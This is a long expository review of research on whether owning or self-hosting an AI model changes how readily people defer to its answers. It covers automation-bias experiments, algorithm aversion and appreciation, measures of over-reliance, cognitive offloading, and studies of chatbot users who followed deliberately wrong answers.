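# Ownership, control and deference to AI systems

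## What do owning, controlling and deferring to an AI system mean?

Most people who use an AI assistant, a program such as ChatGPT that answers questions in ordinary language, use it as a service. The model runs on a company's computers, and the company can change it. Other people download an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can copy, and run it on suitable hardware of their own. People usually think this difference matters because of privacy. There is less research on whether it also affects how much people believe the model's answers.

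Suppose two people with high blood pressure want to know whether they can take ibuprofen for a sore back. One asks a chatbot she pays for by the month. The other asks the same question of an open-weight model running on his laptop, with the wifi off. His laptop can be an ordinary one. Stanley (2025) writes in *What's the Future of AI Language Models as a Decentralized Technology?*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union, that in late 2024 consumer laptops became able to run models as powerful as GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT's paid version in 2023.

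Many people would assume that the man with the laptop is better placed to think for himself, because he gets his answers without going through a company and can change the model if he dislikes how it behaves. Osman (2026), in *Local LLMs Buy a GPU and the Case for Cognitive Security*, argues something similar, writing that "If you can steer a model, you can recognize when one is steering you." Osman, an engineer who helps moderate a large online forum for people who run models at home, thinks that people stop being impressed by fluent prose after a weekend spent changing a model's hidden instructions and watching it invent citations. He argues from experience and offers no measurements, and he acknowledges that a graphics processor "is not a firewall for your beliefs."

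Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, argues that people who rely on AI across their whole lives must keep ownership of their systems, especially of how they are configured, so that no company or government can alter them without permission. FlowingData's *Running an LLM on your laptop* (2025) quotes Giada Pistilli, principal ethicist at the model library Hugging Face, as saying that whoever owns the technology owns the power.

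Osman, Koralus and Pistilli mean slightly different things by owning. Osman accepts that readers may rent or borrow the hardware, as long as they get the model itself. Koralus cares about who can change the settings, and Pistilli about who holds power over whom.

### Five things "my own AI" can mean

*Legal title* is the narrowest meaning of ownership. The subscriber has a contract for access but no title to anything. The man owns his laptop, but he holds the model under a licence, and licences differ in what they permit. Osman also points out that open weights alone don't make a system fully open source, because that requires enough information about the training data and code for others to study and modify the system.

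A second meaning is *where the model runs*. A self-hosted assistant runs on hardware that its user, or the user's organisation, controls. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of the forum r/LocalLLaMA, reports that self-hosting lets members work offline, keep sensitive data on their own machines and avoid silent updates that change the model's behaviour. But local hosting doesn't always give the user control. A nurse whose hospital runs a model in its basement, for example, can have no say over that model. Even on a private laptop, control also depends on the software used to run the model. *AI Got Expensive. Now What?*, by an engineer who discloses working on a competing tool, complains that some local AI apps bring back a distribution channel the vendor controls and store the weights in a format that only one program can read.

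*The power to configure an AI system* comes in degrees. The subscriber can customise her chatbot with standing instructions, but only within limits the provider sets. Osman notes that OpenAI's published rules for its models rank the company's instructions and those of outside developers above the user's. The man can rewrite every instruction the model receives, change how randomly it picks its words, or retrain it.

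*Having built or trained it* is different again, and downloading a file does not count as either. In *Small, personalized language models as a meaningful step*, Raffel (2025) imagines going further, with a "Colin model" that he would maintain himself and that could reproduce his voice and reflect his tastes. Someone could also train a model on their own letters through a company's service without ever hosting it.

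The last meaning is *who the user believes is behind the system*, and the belief may be false. A university can put its crest on a chatbot that runs on a company's model, and an app that looks local can send every question to a distant server. Experimenters can vary the belief while controlling the advice. Liu and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI*, gave 69 people numerical advice for a forecasting game and presented it as coming from an organisation's AI, a personal AI or a human expert. "Personal AI" in their paper means assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which companies run, so the experiment is not evidence about self-hosted AI.

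A person can feel that a thing is "mine" without any of these five. Psychologists call this feeling psychological ownership. The subscriber may well have it after a year of daily conversations, although she owns nothing, has configured nothing and knows which company runs the chatbot. The man may not feel it for a file he downloaded ten minutes ago. So an experiment on the feeling of ownership is not an experiment on hosting, and a result about adjustable settings may not apply to people who only moved a model onto their own hardware.

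### Deference, trust and reliance

Epistemic deference means believing a source's answer because the source gave it, without weighing the reasons oneself. Suppose the chatbot tells the subscriber that a few days of ibuprofen will do no harm. If she simply believes it, she has deferred. If she remembers that her doctor once warned her about such painkillers, checks the leaflet for her blood pressure tablets and then reaches the same view, she has not. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, similarly distinguishes output that replaces a person's own reasons from output that adds to them. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for something very close to deference, adopting AI output with minimal scrutiny.

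Reliance is acting on a system's output, which others can observe, as when someone takes a tablet the system recommended. Trust is an attitude that may or may not lead to reliance. Over-reliance is accepting the system's advice when it is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) treats over-reliance as a behaviour rather than a feeling, and gives the example of a programmer who accepts code with a security hole despite having the expertise to reject it.

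In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis (2026) say that appropriate reliance requires a person to be able to tell good advice from bad, as well as to follow the good and reject the bad. Someone who accepts everything from a very accurate machine will usually end up right, but only by going along with it.

How much people say they trust an AI assistant is a poor guide to what they do. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026) describes a cross-cultural study in which people reported trusting AI moral advisers less than human ones but revised their judgments about as much after advice from either. Some people also report trusting a system they never use. Ibrahim and colleagues explain part of the gap between reported trust and behavior by noting that people also rely on a system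 to save time or effort, whatever they think of it.

Deference is even harder to measure with a questionnaire, because it concerns how a person came to hold a belief, and people may not notice that they skipped the reasons for it. *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026) followed software engineering students through a project with AI tools. Almost all of them reported high confidence in their own programming beforehand, and after each phase almost all reported that AI had helped them reach their goals or save time. These answers showed no sign of a problem, but students also described surrendering their judgment to the tools. The researchers concluded that closed survey questions were the wrong way to detect this and suggested focus groups as one alternative.

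Researchers can observe reliance in people's behaviour, but they have to infer deference, because the subscriber may take the same tablet whether or not they checked the leaflet. The inference is strongest when the advice was wrong and the person had the means to see that.

### Two measures and their traps

When the answer is a number, researchers usually ask for an estimate, show the advice and ask again. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person then covers:

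weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the subscriber guesses that 40 in 100 people with a sore back recover within a month. The assistant's figure is 60, and she settles on 55. She has moved 15 of a possible 20, so the weight is 0.75. Zero would mean that she ignored the advice and 1 that she adopted it outright. (Anyone who looks the measure up in Raees and Papangelis's appendix will find the fraction upside down.)

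The measure works poorly in some cases. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of pathologists' use of AI advice, notes that it is negative when people move away from the advice and undefined when their first estimate equals the advice, because the formula then divides by zero. A first estimate close to the advice can also produce an extreme value. For example, moving from 59 to 62 after advice of 60 gives a weight of 3.

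Averages can also mislead. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* gives 0.3 as the typical mean in experiments of this kind, and repeats a warning that such a mean may conceal a mixture. Ten people would produce it if each moved three tenths of the way towards the advice, or if three adopted the advice completely and seven ignored it. In the second case, only those three matter to a study of deference.

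A high weight on the assistant's figure is not a fault in itself. In Liu and Sinchaisri's model, a person weights each source by how precise she thinks it is. If her own guess is 40, the assistant's figure is 60, and she thinks the assistant's figure is three times as precise as hers, the model puts her final estimate at (40 + 3 × 60) / 4 = 55. So she could have reached the weight of 0.75 by thinking hard about whether she or the assistant was more likely to be right.

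For yes-or-no questions the commonest measure is simpler. Count the wrong answers that the person accepted and divide by the wrong answers the machine gave. Accepting 12 out of 20 makes an over-reliance rate of 60%. The trouble is that some of those 12 may have been the person's own mistakes. Here is an invented record of 100 questions:

| Machine's answer | Person's first answer | Questions | Person ends with the machine's answer |
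|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 15 | 7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 5 | 5 |
| Right | Wrong | 20 | 16 |
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |

The rate is 60%, as before. But someone who never looked at the advice would still be counted as accepting the five errors they had already made, and would score 25%. Raees and Papangelis use a stricter formula, which counts only the times the person switched from a right answer to a wrong one and divides by the number of questions on which person and machine at first disagreed. That gives 7 out of 35, or 20%. Two papers could therefore report 60% and 20% for the same behaviour, so readers need to know how a rate was calculated to interpret it.

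Two fractions that Raees and Papangelis take from earlier work by Max Schemmer and colleagues are more informative. The first is how often people kept their answer when they were right and the machine was wrong, which here was 8 times in 15. The second is how often they switched when they were wrong and the machine was right, which was 16 times in 20. Both require a record of the person's first answer, which 20 of the 22 experiments in the review collected. People asking an AI system about a sore back seldom write down their own view first, and the reply may be partly right, so these measures suit the laboratory better than ordinary use.

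### Three claims inside one assumption

The idea that the man with the laptop thinks more independently contains three claims, and each could be true while the others are false.

One claim is that owners defer less, meaning they would show a lower weight of advice and change fewer answers. None of the writers who favour local models offers a measurement of this, and less deference would not clearly be better. The person in the table ends with 84 right answers, compared with 80 for the machine alone and 75 for someone who ignored it. Owners might also defer less because their models give weaker answers, which people ought to rely on less. Open-weight models trail the best hosted ones, by around six months on the estimate that Raffel cites. To attribute the difference to ownership, a study would have to give owners and non-owners the same model.

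Another claim is that owners defer more accurately, following good advice and rejecting bad. This is closest to what Osman has in mind, since a person who has watched a model make things up should be quicker to notice when it does so. Owners could defer more accurately without deferring less overall. The person in the table switched to the machine's answer 23 times, 7 times for the worse and 16 for the better. If 3 of those switches had been for the worse and 20 for the better, the final score would have been 92.

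The remaining claim is that owners are less exposed to steering by someone else. This is the main concern of Koralus and Pistilli, and it depends on other people's power over the system rather than the user's habits. Someone can believe every output of a model that no company can access, and a subscriber who checks every answer may still, as Osman complains, have no way of knowing whether the provider replaced the model overnight. Keeping the model file on a laptop prevents that replacement, provided the surrounding software does not change the file, but it does not undo what the developers built in beforehand. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), a project to build AI search that an organisation can run without an outside provider, gives the example of a Chinese open-weight model that may deny the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre wherever it runs. Its owner can try to retrain it, but success on the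 tested topics does not show that every unwanted behaviour has gone.

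## How readily do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

People must already accept a fair number of a machine's mistakes for ownership to make them accept fewer. Psychologists were measuring this long before chatbots existed, mostly in people who monitor automated equipment. They use the term *automation bias* for the tendency to rely on an aid's output instead of looking for evidence oneself, and they sort the errors it causes into two kinds.

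A person makes an error of omission by missing something because the aid did not flag it. The subscriber would make one if her chatbot listed the side effects of ibuprofen but left out that it can raise blood pressure, and she took it without considering that risk. An error of commission is following a wrong instruction, either without checking it or despite contradictory information. She would make one if the chatbot told her that ibuprofen was fine with her tablets and she took it despite a warning in the leaflet in the box. Errors of omission are probably harder to guard against, because she can check an instruction she has been given, but nothing prompts her to look for a missing warning.

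### The flight-simulator experiments

Much of the early evidence comes from a group around the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier, who worked with NASA in the 1990s. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to the agency, describes an experiment in which 80 undergraduates flew a simple simulator. They had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick, press a button when a gauge went into its red zone, and press another when they passed a marker on a map. Half of them also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. The experimenters told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right.

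Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, while students without it, who had to watch the gauges the whole time, missed 0.18. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, although the correct reading was on the same screen.

Students who used the aid still did better, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, against 84 for those without it. They underestimated its accuracy, guessing that its instructions were right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%, but they still followed most of its bad instructions. This counts against Osman's idea that people who have seen a model's faults are less easily misled by it.

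Attention explains part of this. The joystick needed constant work, so checking the gauges took attention away from it, and a student who relied on the aid instead would do no worse on most events. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, who reviewed this research in 2010, argued that people stop monitoring an automated system mainly when other tasks compete for their attention, and that automation bias depends on attention in a similar way. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices. Oddly, Skitka's students did not seem to gain much from looking less. Those with the aid were no better with the joystick than those without it, and they rated the session just as difficult.

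Skitka then tried several ways to prevent the errors, with 144 students who worked alone or in pairs. Working with a second person made no difference, and neither did showing the word "Verify" beside every instruction or telling students that they must check. Explaining automation bias to them beforehand did help. Students who had heard about it followed an average of 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students with the ordinary training, but they missed just as many unannounced events. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. That is close to Skitka's result, since even the students who had been told about the bias still followed more than two of the six wrong instructions on average.

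Responsibility also seems to matter, though the evidence is weaker. In the first experiment, students who agreed that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors of both kinds. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, ran simulated flights with professional pilots and tried to make some of them feel accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors. The researchers found this pattern only when they went back over the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots were also prone to "remember" indications they expected but that had not been there, so someone can make a mistake and sincerely believe that they checked.

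### Advice from expert systems

Using an expert system is more like asking a question and reading the answer than watching gauges is. These programs, popular in the 1980s and 1990s, applied rules taken from human specialists to a particular case and recommended what to do.

Dijkstra (1999), in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, gave 71 people cases in which the system's advice was wrong. Thirty-six of them agreed with it every time. Those 36 reported less mental effort than the other 35, remembered less afterwards and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that they had hardly studied the advice and had simply trusted the system, which makes the study unusually direct evidence of epistemic deference. It does not give a rate of over-reliance, because the other 35 had disagreed at least once but could include people who accepted the wrong advice in every other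 case.

People may defer partly because of what they believe about computers in general. In *Persuasiveness of expert systems* (Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga, 1998), 84 people received the same arguments under different labels and judged an expert system to be more objective and rational than a human adviser. In *Cooperative Human-Computer Decision Making* (1994), people accepted an automated diagnosis more often when the machine reported higher confidence, even when the diagnosis was wrong, and they looked at less information before deciding. Checking less is a sensible way to save effort if the machine reports high confidence only when it is right.

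Professionals also follow wrong advice from machines. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites an earlier experiment by Tsai and colleagues in which physicians read electrocardiograms, the traces of the heart's electrical activity. Correct advice from a computer made them more accurate, but wrong advice made them far less accurate than with no advice.

Knowing who owned the machines in this research would be useful, because some organisations built their own. *Expert systems*, by staff of the oil company Arco, describes small systems that the company's petroleum specialists built with experienced developers. Arco may not have been typical. Blaskovich and McAllister (2007), in *Organizational Reasons For Decision Aid Implementation*, surveyed large hospitals about software for financial decisions. Of the 45 that replied, 93.3% had bought the software rather than built it in-house.

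Even an in-house system belongs to the employer, and most of the people who use it did not write its rules. The experiments are even further from private ownership. The students in Skitka's experiment used NASA's software for a single session in return for course credit, and Dijkstra was testing a theory of persuasion. These experiments show what people do with a machine in which they have no particular stake, so they are a reasonable baseline, but they don't test whether owners would do better.

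### Good advice that people ignore

There is just as much evidence that people ignore good advice from machines. *The Recalcitrance of Overconfidence and its Contribution to Decision Aid Neglect* (Sieck and Arkes, 2005) describes a simple equation that predicts acute ischaemic heart disease, in which too little blood reaches the heart. Its developers wanted to prevent some of the quarter of a million unnecessary admissions to coronary care units each year. The equation was highly accurate when they tested it in an emergency room where physicians had to use it. Once its use became voluntary, physicians in the same emergency room used it for 2.8% of patients.

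This is the nearest thing to a home-grown tool in any of these studies, but its local origins did not keep it in use. The physicians may not have thought of it as theirs. The other cases that Sieck and Arkes collect are similar. Only 2 of 91 auditors consistently used an aid for rating bonds. Among emergency physicians in the United States, 96% had heard of a simple and effective rule for diagnosing broken ankles, but only 31% said they used it always or most of the time.

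One explanation is that people think they are doing well enough without help. Sieck and Arkes asked students to predict, from five facts about a prospective juror, whether that person favoured physician-assisted suicide. The students could look at the prediction of a statistical equation that was right 77% of the time. They seldom looked, did worse than the equation and were greatly overconfident. Telling them after each case whether they had been right did not correct this. In a third experiment, the researchers gave students fuller feedback on how their confidence compared with their results. This reduced their overconfidence, and they then used the equation more and made better predictions.

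Knowing more about a subject can make people worse at using good advice. Sieck and Arkes also recount an older experiment in which people had to pick baseball's most valuable player from three candidates for each of 19 seasons. The experimenters told them that always choosing the player whose team had finished highest would be right about 75% of the time. People who knew more about baseball relied less on this rule, felt more confident and got fewer answers right.

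The people who most need an aid may be reluctant to use it. *An analysis of users' reactions to an expert advisory system* reports two experiments with ADGAME, a program that advised players of a competitive business game. Players were reluctant to use the program when it was optional, especially those the researchers regarded as the "worst" potential users.

Lehner, Mullin and Cohen (2013), in *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?*, show that overruling a machine helps only if the person can tell when the machine, or they themselves, are likely to be wrong. Without that ability, considering the advice and sometimes rejecting it is counterproductive. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and its owner 70%. If the owner uses their own answer in a random half of cases, they will be right 75% of the time, and would have done better to accept all of the model's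 answers.

### Aversion and appreciation

For some years researchers called people's reluctance to use good decision aids *algorithm aversion*, and many assumed it was the normal reaction to a machine's advice. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite. They asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph, gave everyone the same advice of 163 pounds (he weighed 164), and let them guess again. Some were told that the advice came from an algorithm, and others that it was the average guess of earlier participants. On average, people moved 45% of the way from their first guess to the advice when they thought it came from an algorithm, and 30% when they thought it came from other people.

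The same thing happened when participants forecast the chart positions of songs (weights of 0.37 and 0.21), and even when they predicted how attractive one stranger would find another (0.38 and 0.26). Logg and colleagues described this last experiment to 119 academic researchers and asked them to predict the result. On average, the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

People in these experiments preferred a machine's advice to another person's, but the results don't show that they were gullible. The advice in the weight experiment was almost perfect, and people still moved less than halfway towards it. The preference was weaker when people had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own. It was also weaker among professionals who make forecasts regularly, who relied on the algorithm less than lay people did and were less accurate as a result. *I Can Do Better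 Than Your AI* reports a similar pattern among 529 people who played a decision game with an intelligent assistant. Those who said they were familiar with the task reported more trust in the assistant but followed it less.

There is also evidence that people are averse to algorithms, but it is narrower than often claimed. It comes largely from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey, in which people who had seen an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to use it, even though it outperformed them. Logg and colleagues point out that other researchers often cite this paper as proof that people distrust algorithms in general. But people in its control conditions, who had not seen the algorithm at work, chose it more often than they chose themselves or another person.

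People seem fairly willing to use an algorithm at first, but less willing once they see it fail. This evidence suggests that hobbyists who spend a weekend watching their own model invent citations will rely on it less afterwards. But the people in the 2015 experiments became less willing to use an algorithm that performed better than they did. Their behavior therefore supports the claim that owners would defer less, but not the more useful claim that they would become better at telling good answers from bad.

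### Wrong answers from a language model

Unlike the research above, Shaw and Nave's three experiments used a chatbot. They planted errors in its answers to test for "cognitive surrender". The experiments included more than 1,300 people and nearly 10,000 trials, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026), which is part of the business school where both researchers work.

The participants answered seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. For example, if a mug and a spoon cost £11 together, and the mug costs £10 more than the spoon, how much does the spoon cost? The answer is 50p, but most people first think of £1, which would make the mug cost £11 by itself. Each puzzle had a chat window beside it running GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, which people could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with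 a short, confident explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had the assistant and 121 did not. Those who had it consulted it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. In the later experiments, some people had a 30-second limit. Others received 20 cents and a ticket in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned immediately whether they had been right.

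| Condition | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 92.7% | 79.8% |
| Second, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Second, 30 seconds per puzzle | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Third, no payment or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Third, payment and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Like the simple over-reliance rate, the 79.8% includes mistakes that people would have made anyway. People without the assistant got 54% of the puzzles wrong. If those who consulted it were about as good at puzzles as everyone else, the assistant accounts for only about 26 of every 80 wrong answers they accepted. The true number may be lower, because people who found the puzzles hard were perhaps more likely to ask for help.

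The assistant's wrong answers still lowered accuracy substantially, even though people were free to ignore the chat window. Participants without the assistant answered 45.8% of the puzzles correctly. Those with it answered 71.0% correctly when it was set to be right and 31.5% when it was set to be wrong, counting the puzzles on which they never consulted it. Having the assistant also raised people's confidence to 77 out of 100, against 65 for those working alone, and confidence did not fall reliably among people who happened to receive more wrong answers.

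It was reasonable for participants to expect good answers, since ordinary chatbots seldom fail on puzzles this simple, but this assistant was wrong about half the time. In the first experiment, someone whose reported trust in AI was one standard deviation above average had about three and a half times the odds of following a wrong answer. People who did better on a short intelligence test followed fewer wrong answers.

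Time pressure had less effect than the cockpit research might suggest. It made people worse at the puzzles but no more likely to accept a wrong answer. One reason could be that a countdown doesn't divide attention the way a second task does. Skitka's students had to take their attention off the joystick to check a gauge, while Shaw and Nave's participants had only one task.

Payment and feedback worked much better, more than doubling the share of wrong answers that people rejected, from 20.0% to 42.3%. Everyone who got one also got the other, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Payment and feedback also made people try harder and do better at the puzzles without help, so they had more right answers to lose when the assistant was wrong. On the one puzzle where the assistant was unavailable, these people were right 64.2% of the time, compared with 45.5% when a wrong assistant was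 available, a loss of nearly 19 percentage points. For people without payment or feedback, the loss was about 12 points, from 42.4% to 30.7%.

*Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a selective survey of economic experiments since 2020, finds neither a general aversion to algorithms nor a general appreciation of them. People leave useful systems unused because they can't see how the systems work, want to keep their autonomy or distrust the institution behind them, but they also over-rely on deficient systems. The survey draws on experiments that pay people according to their decisions and do not deceive them, and most of Shaw and Nave's conditions would not meet those standards. Shaw and Nave's participants nonetheless fit the survey's findings, since they rejected wrong answers more often than right ones but, in the first experiment, still accepted far too many wrong ones.

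### Which causes could ownership touch?

Several causes of over-reliance don't depend on who owns the machine. Someone asking about ibuprofen while cooking dinner has little attention to spare for the leaflet, wherever the model runs. The same open-weight model writes equally fluent and confident sentences on a laptop and on a company's server. Owning a model also doesn't help with a mistake the owner would have made anyway, such as getting the price of the spoon wrong. And if the model is usually right, its owner will find that checking is seldom worth the effort, as the students in the simulator could have found.

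The effect of ownership on feedback is less obvious. Feedback was part of what helped in Shaw and Nave's third experiment, and it helped Sieck and Arkes's students once it showed them how overconfident they were. But people don't find out which of last week's answers were wrong just by running a model on their own laptop. They could get some of this feedback by testing the model on questions they can already answer, but they could do the same with a subscription.

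Owning a model might change what people believe about it. Someone who has rewritten a model's instructions and seen its answers change may find it harder to see the model as objective, which is how Dijkstra and colleagues found people saw expert systems. He might also feel more responsible for its answers, since he chose the model and set it up. If he is like the pilots who felt accountable, he would check more. But Mosier and colleagues could not produce this benefit by making pilots accountable from outside, so it presumably depends on whether he actually feels responsible, and moving a file onto a laptop may not be enough to make him feel that way.

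Ownership could also increase over-reliance. Irlenbusch lists distrust of institutions and concern for autonomy among the reasons people reject useful AI, and running a model at home is meant to address both. Someone who was reluctant to rely on a company's chatbot for those reasons would have less reason to be reluctant with his own. He would then accept more of its good answers, and also more of its bad ones unless he became better at spotting errors.

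## What do people stop doing for themselves when a tool can do it?

People can follow a machine's wrong answer only if they first ask the machine. The man with the laptop could try to remember what his doctor said about painkillers, or get up and read the leaflet. If he types the question instead, he is doing what psychologists call cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head to reduce the mental work of a task. *Cognitive Offloading* (Risko and Gilbert, 2016) gives two everyday examples, setting a phone reminder for an appointment and tilting one's head to look at a rotated picture.

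People can offload a question to an AI system without deferring to it. Someone might ask a model which painkillers raise blood pressure and then think through the answer himself. But people who ask more often have more occasions to defer, and may get less practice at the thinking needed to spot a mistake.

### Deciding whether to ask

Risko and Gilbert argue that people weigh the effort of doing a task in their heads against the effort of using a tool. Their confidence in their own ability and in the tool can also affect the choice, and that confidence may be mistaken.

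People sometimes choose well what to leave to a tool. In *A role for metamemory in cognitive offloading*, Hu, Luo and Fleming (2019) asked participants to learn pairs of words and let them save some of the pairs on a computer. Participants saved the hardest pairs and did better in the memory test as a result.

Other experiments suggest that people offload more than they should. In one memory task, participants choose between earning 10 points for each item they remember unaided and earning fewer points for each item they remember with a reminder. Suppose someone remembers 55% of the items unaided and all of them with reminders. Her memory alone earns an average of 5.5 points per item, so she should refuse reminders at 5 points each and accept them at 6. Participants tend to choose reminders more often than would maximize their score.

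Whether less confident people rely more on tools is less settled. *The role of short-term memory, type of practice and metacognitive judgments* (2025) notes that less confident people set more reminders in several earlier experiments, but reports no such link in a task where people heard letters and could write them down. People's ratings of how much effort the writing took didn't predict how often they did it either. Writing down a letter may be too easy for differences in effort to matter.

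If the account is roughly right, moving a model onto a laptop changes only some of what the man weighs up. Remembering his doctor's advice takes as much effort as before. Asking becomes easier because the model works without an internet connection, nobody else has to see the question, and another question uses only a little electricity. The subscriber doesn't pay per question either, at least until she reaches the limit of her plan, so he saves money mainly compared with people who pay by use. But asking becomes more trouble if the model takes a minute to reply, or replies so badly that he has to try again.

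The owner of a fast and capable local model will probably ask it more often than the owner of a slow or weak one. Confidence in the model also matters, and Osman's would presumably fall after his weekend of invented citations. These predictions about how often people ask come from experiments with word pairs, letters and reminders, which did not compare self-hosted assistants with company services.

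### Skill and memory

The worry that aids stop people learning predates chatbots. In *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior*, Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997) argued that structured decision aids can lead inexperienced people to treat a task mechanically, without getting involved in the judgment. This matters in offices, where people gain experience mainly by doing the work. Glover and colleagues compared people working with and without an aid to examine whether one that needs no active thought can impede learning. They also examined whether people rely on an aid they know leaves out something relevant.

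That second possibility is a problem for the idea that owners are safer because they know their model's limits. The man may know that his model was never given his medical records and still take its advice as though it had been.

Pilot training gives a clearer example of lost learning. In research that Lintern and Roscoe described in 1980, trainees could fly without errors while a simulator guided them along the correct landing path, but the guidance left them with poorer landing skills, which showed only once it was turned off.

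People can also remember less when a tool stores information for them. *No conclusive evidence that difficult general knowledge questions cause a "Google Stroop effect"* (2020) summarises a much-cited 2011 paper in which people who expected to be able to look something up later remembered less of it, but were better at remembering where to find it. In a museum experiment, visitors remembered fewer of the objects they had photographed than of those they had only looked at. The 2020 study tried to replicate a different result from the 2011 paper, that hard questions make people think of computers and search engines, but its findings were inconclusive.

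It often makes sense to forget what one can look up, unless remembering it would have raised a doubt. If the subscriber had left her doctor's warning about painkillers in an old chat and forgotten it, for example, she might have had no reason to check the leaflet. Owning the model could make this slightly worse, since someone who knows the file will still be on his disk next year has less reason to remember its answers.

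### Mistaking the tool's knowledge for one's own

People can also lose track of how much they know. Fisher, Goddu and Keil (2015) ran nine experiments with questions such as how a zip works. Half the participants looked up the answers online, and the other half received the same answers directly. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated topics without help. Those who had searched rated themselves higher, although both groups had read the same answers. Their ratings rose even when the search turned up nothing useful.

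Adrian Ward of the University of Texas at Austin found a similar confusion in eight studies, according to The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society. People who had searched online sometimes could not tell what they knew from what they had found there, and could become overconfident about what they would remember later.

Eliseev and Marsh (2023), in *Understanding why searching the internet inflates confidence in explanatory ability*, repeated the basic result across four experiments. In the last one, some participants saw a list of search results with short previews instead of searching, then read the explanations. They were as confident as people who had searched for themselves. Eliseev and Marsh think a preview makes the full text feel familiar when people read it. That can't be the whole explanation if useless searches also raise people's ratings, as Fisher reports.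 But it is a reason not to assume the same effect with a chatbot, which usually gives a finished answer without a list of previews.

Another explanation is that people take the ease of finding an answer as a sign of their own ability. Flanagin and Lew (2023), in *Individual Inferences in Web-Based Information Environments*, tested this with 178 people and 15 trivia questions. One group searched for each answer immediately, a second had to think for six seconds first, and a third had to try to answer all the questions before searching for any. This third group rated their thinking ability lower than the other two groups did, and expected to do worse on a future quiz without a search engine. Thinking for six seconds made no difference to either rating.

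The people who searched immediately did not rate themselves above those who had to wait, so ease cannot be all that mattered. Flanagin and Lew suggest that writing down an answer also makes it clearer to people what they knew beforehand, and many of them must have realized how little that was. On this evidence, a model that takes a few seconds to reply would not protect its owner from the confusion. Writing down his own answer first might, and a subscriber could do that just as easily.

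People may find it harder to tell their own ideas from a tool's when the tool feels like part of them. *From metacognitive beliefs to strategy selection*, a paper on offloading, cites research in which people perceived their external memories as part of themselves. An owner whose model has details of his projects and writes in the style he asked for hardly needs to adjust its answers, and a month later he may find it hard to say which ideas were his.

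One fairly direct test used search engines rather than AI. Flanagin and Lew describe an earlier experiment in which students looked up trivia answers using either their own phone or laptop or a laboratory device. The 115 students then rated their own thinking, memory and ability to find information. Those who had used their own device rated themselves 5.21 on average on a seven-point scale, against 4.93 for the others. They did not answer more questions correctly, and those using their own phones got fewer right than students using either their own or the laboratory's laptops.

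This is a small difference in how people rated themselves, and it doesn't show whether they would follow wrong advice. The students were also more familiar with their own devices, which may explain the difference instead of ownership. More importantly, they owned the device but not the search engine. A subscriber who uses ChatGPT on her own phone and the man who runs his model on his own laptop are both in the same position as those students, so the experiment is a reason to be careful with both. Testing whether hosting adds anything would require putting the same assistant on people's own devices, running it locally for half of them and on a company's server for the rest, and telling them which they had. No published experiment appears to have done this.

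### Handing over judgment

People using a search engine still have to choose between pages and put the information together, but a language model can do both for them. In a survey of knowledge workers that Lee and colleagues published in 2025, people who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking when they used it, while people who were more confident in themselves reported more. These are workers' own accounts, and they don't show whether the confidence or the critical thinking came first. Someone who checks a lot of answers may become less confident in the AI because of what they find.

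Greater self-confidence would not necessarily help owners. The students in Sieck and Arkes's study ignored good advice because they were too confident in themselves, and the experiments on searching show that some self-confidence comes from the tool. It is unclear whether confidence that comes from a tool also goes with more critical thinking.

People hand over personal judgments to AI models, as well as fact-finding and analysis. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) studied personal questions that have no correct answer to look up, such as whether to quit a job. They distinguish between asking a model for a verdict and asking for help in reaching one. Someone who asks "Was my manager unfair to criticize me?" is requesting a verdict, while someone who asks what might make such criticism fair or unfair still has to reach the verdict herself.

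In two public collections of conversations, more than 90% of the requests to interpret people or to judge whether something was right asked for a verdict, as did slightly under half of the requests about what to do. Cheng and colleagues also analysed 140,834 messages that 52 consenting people had sent between December 2022 and August 2026. They checked a language model's labels against those of human readers, then used the model to sort the messages. For any one person, the odds that a personal question asked for a verdict rose by about 40% a year. The number of messages each person sent also doubled every year, so requests for a verdict became much more common without clearly making up a larger share of all messages.

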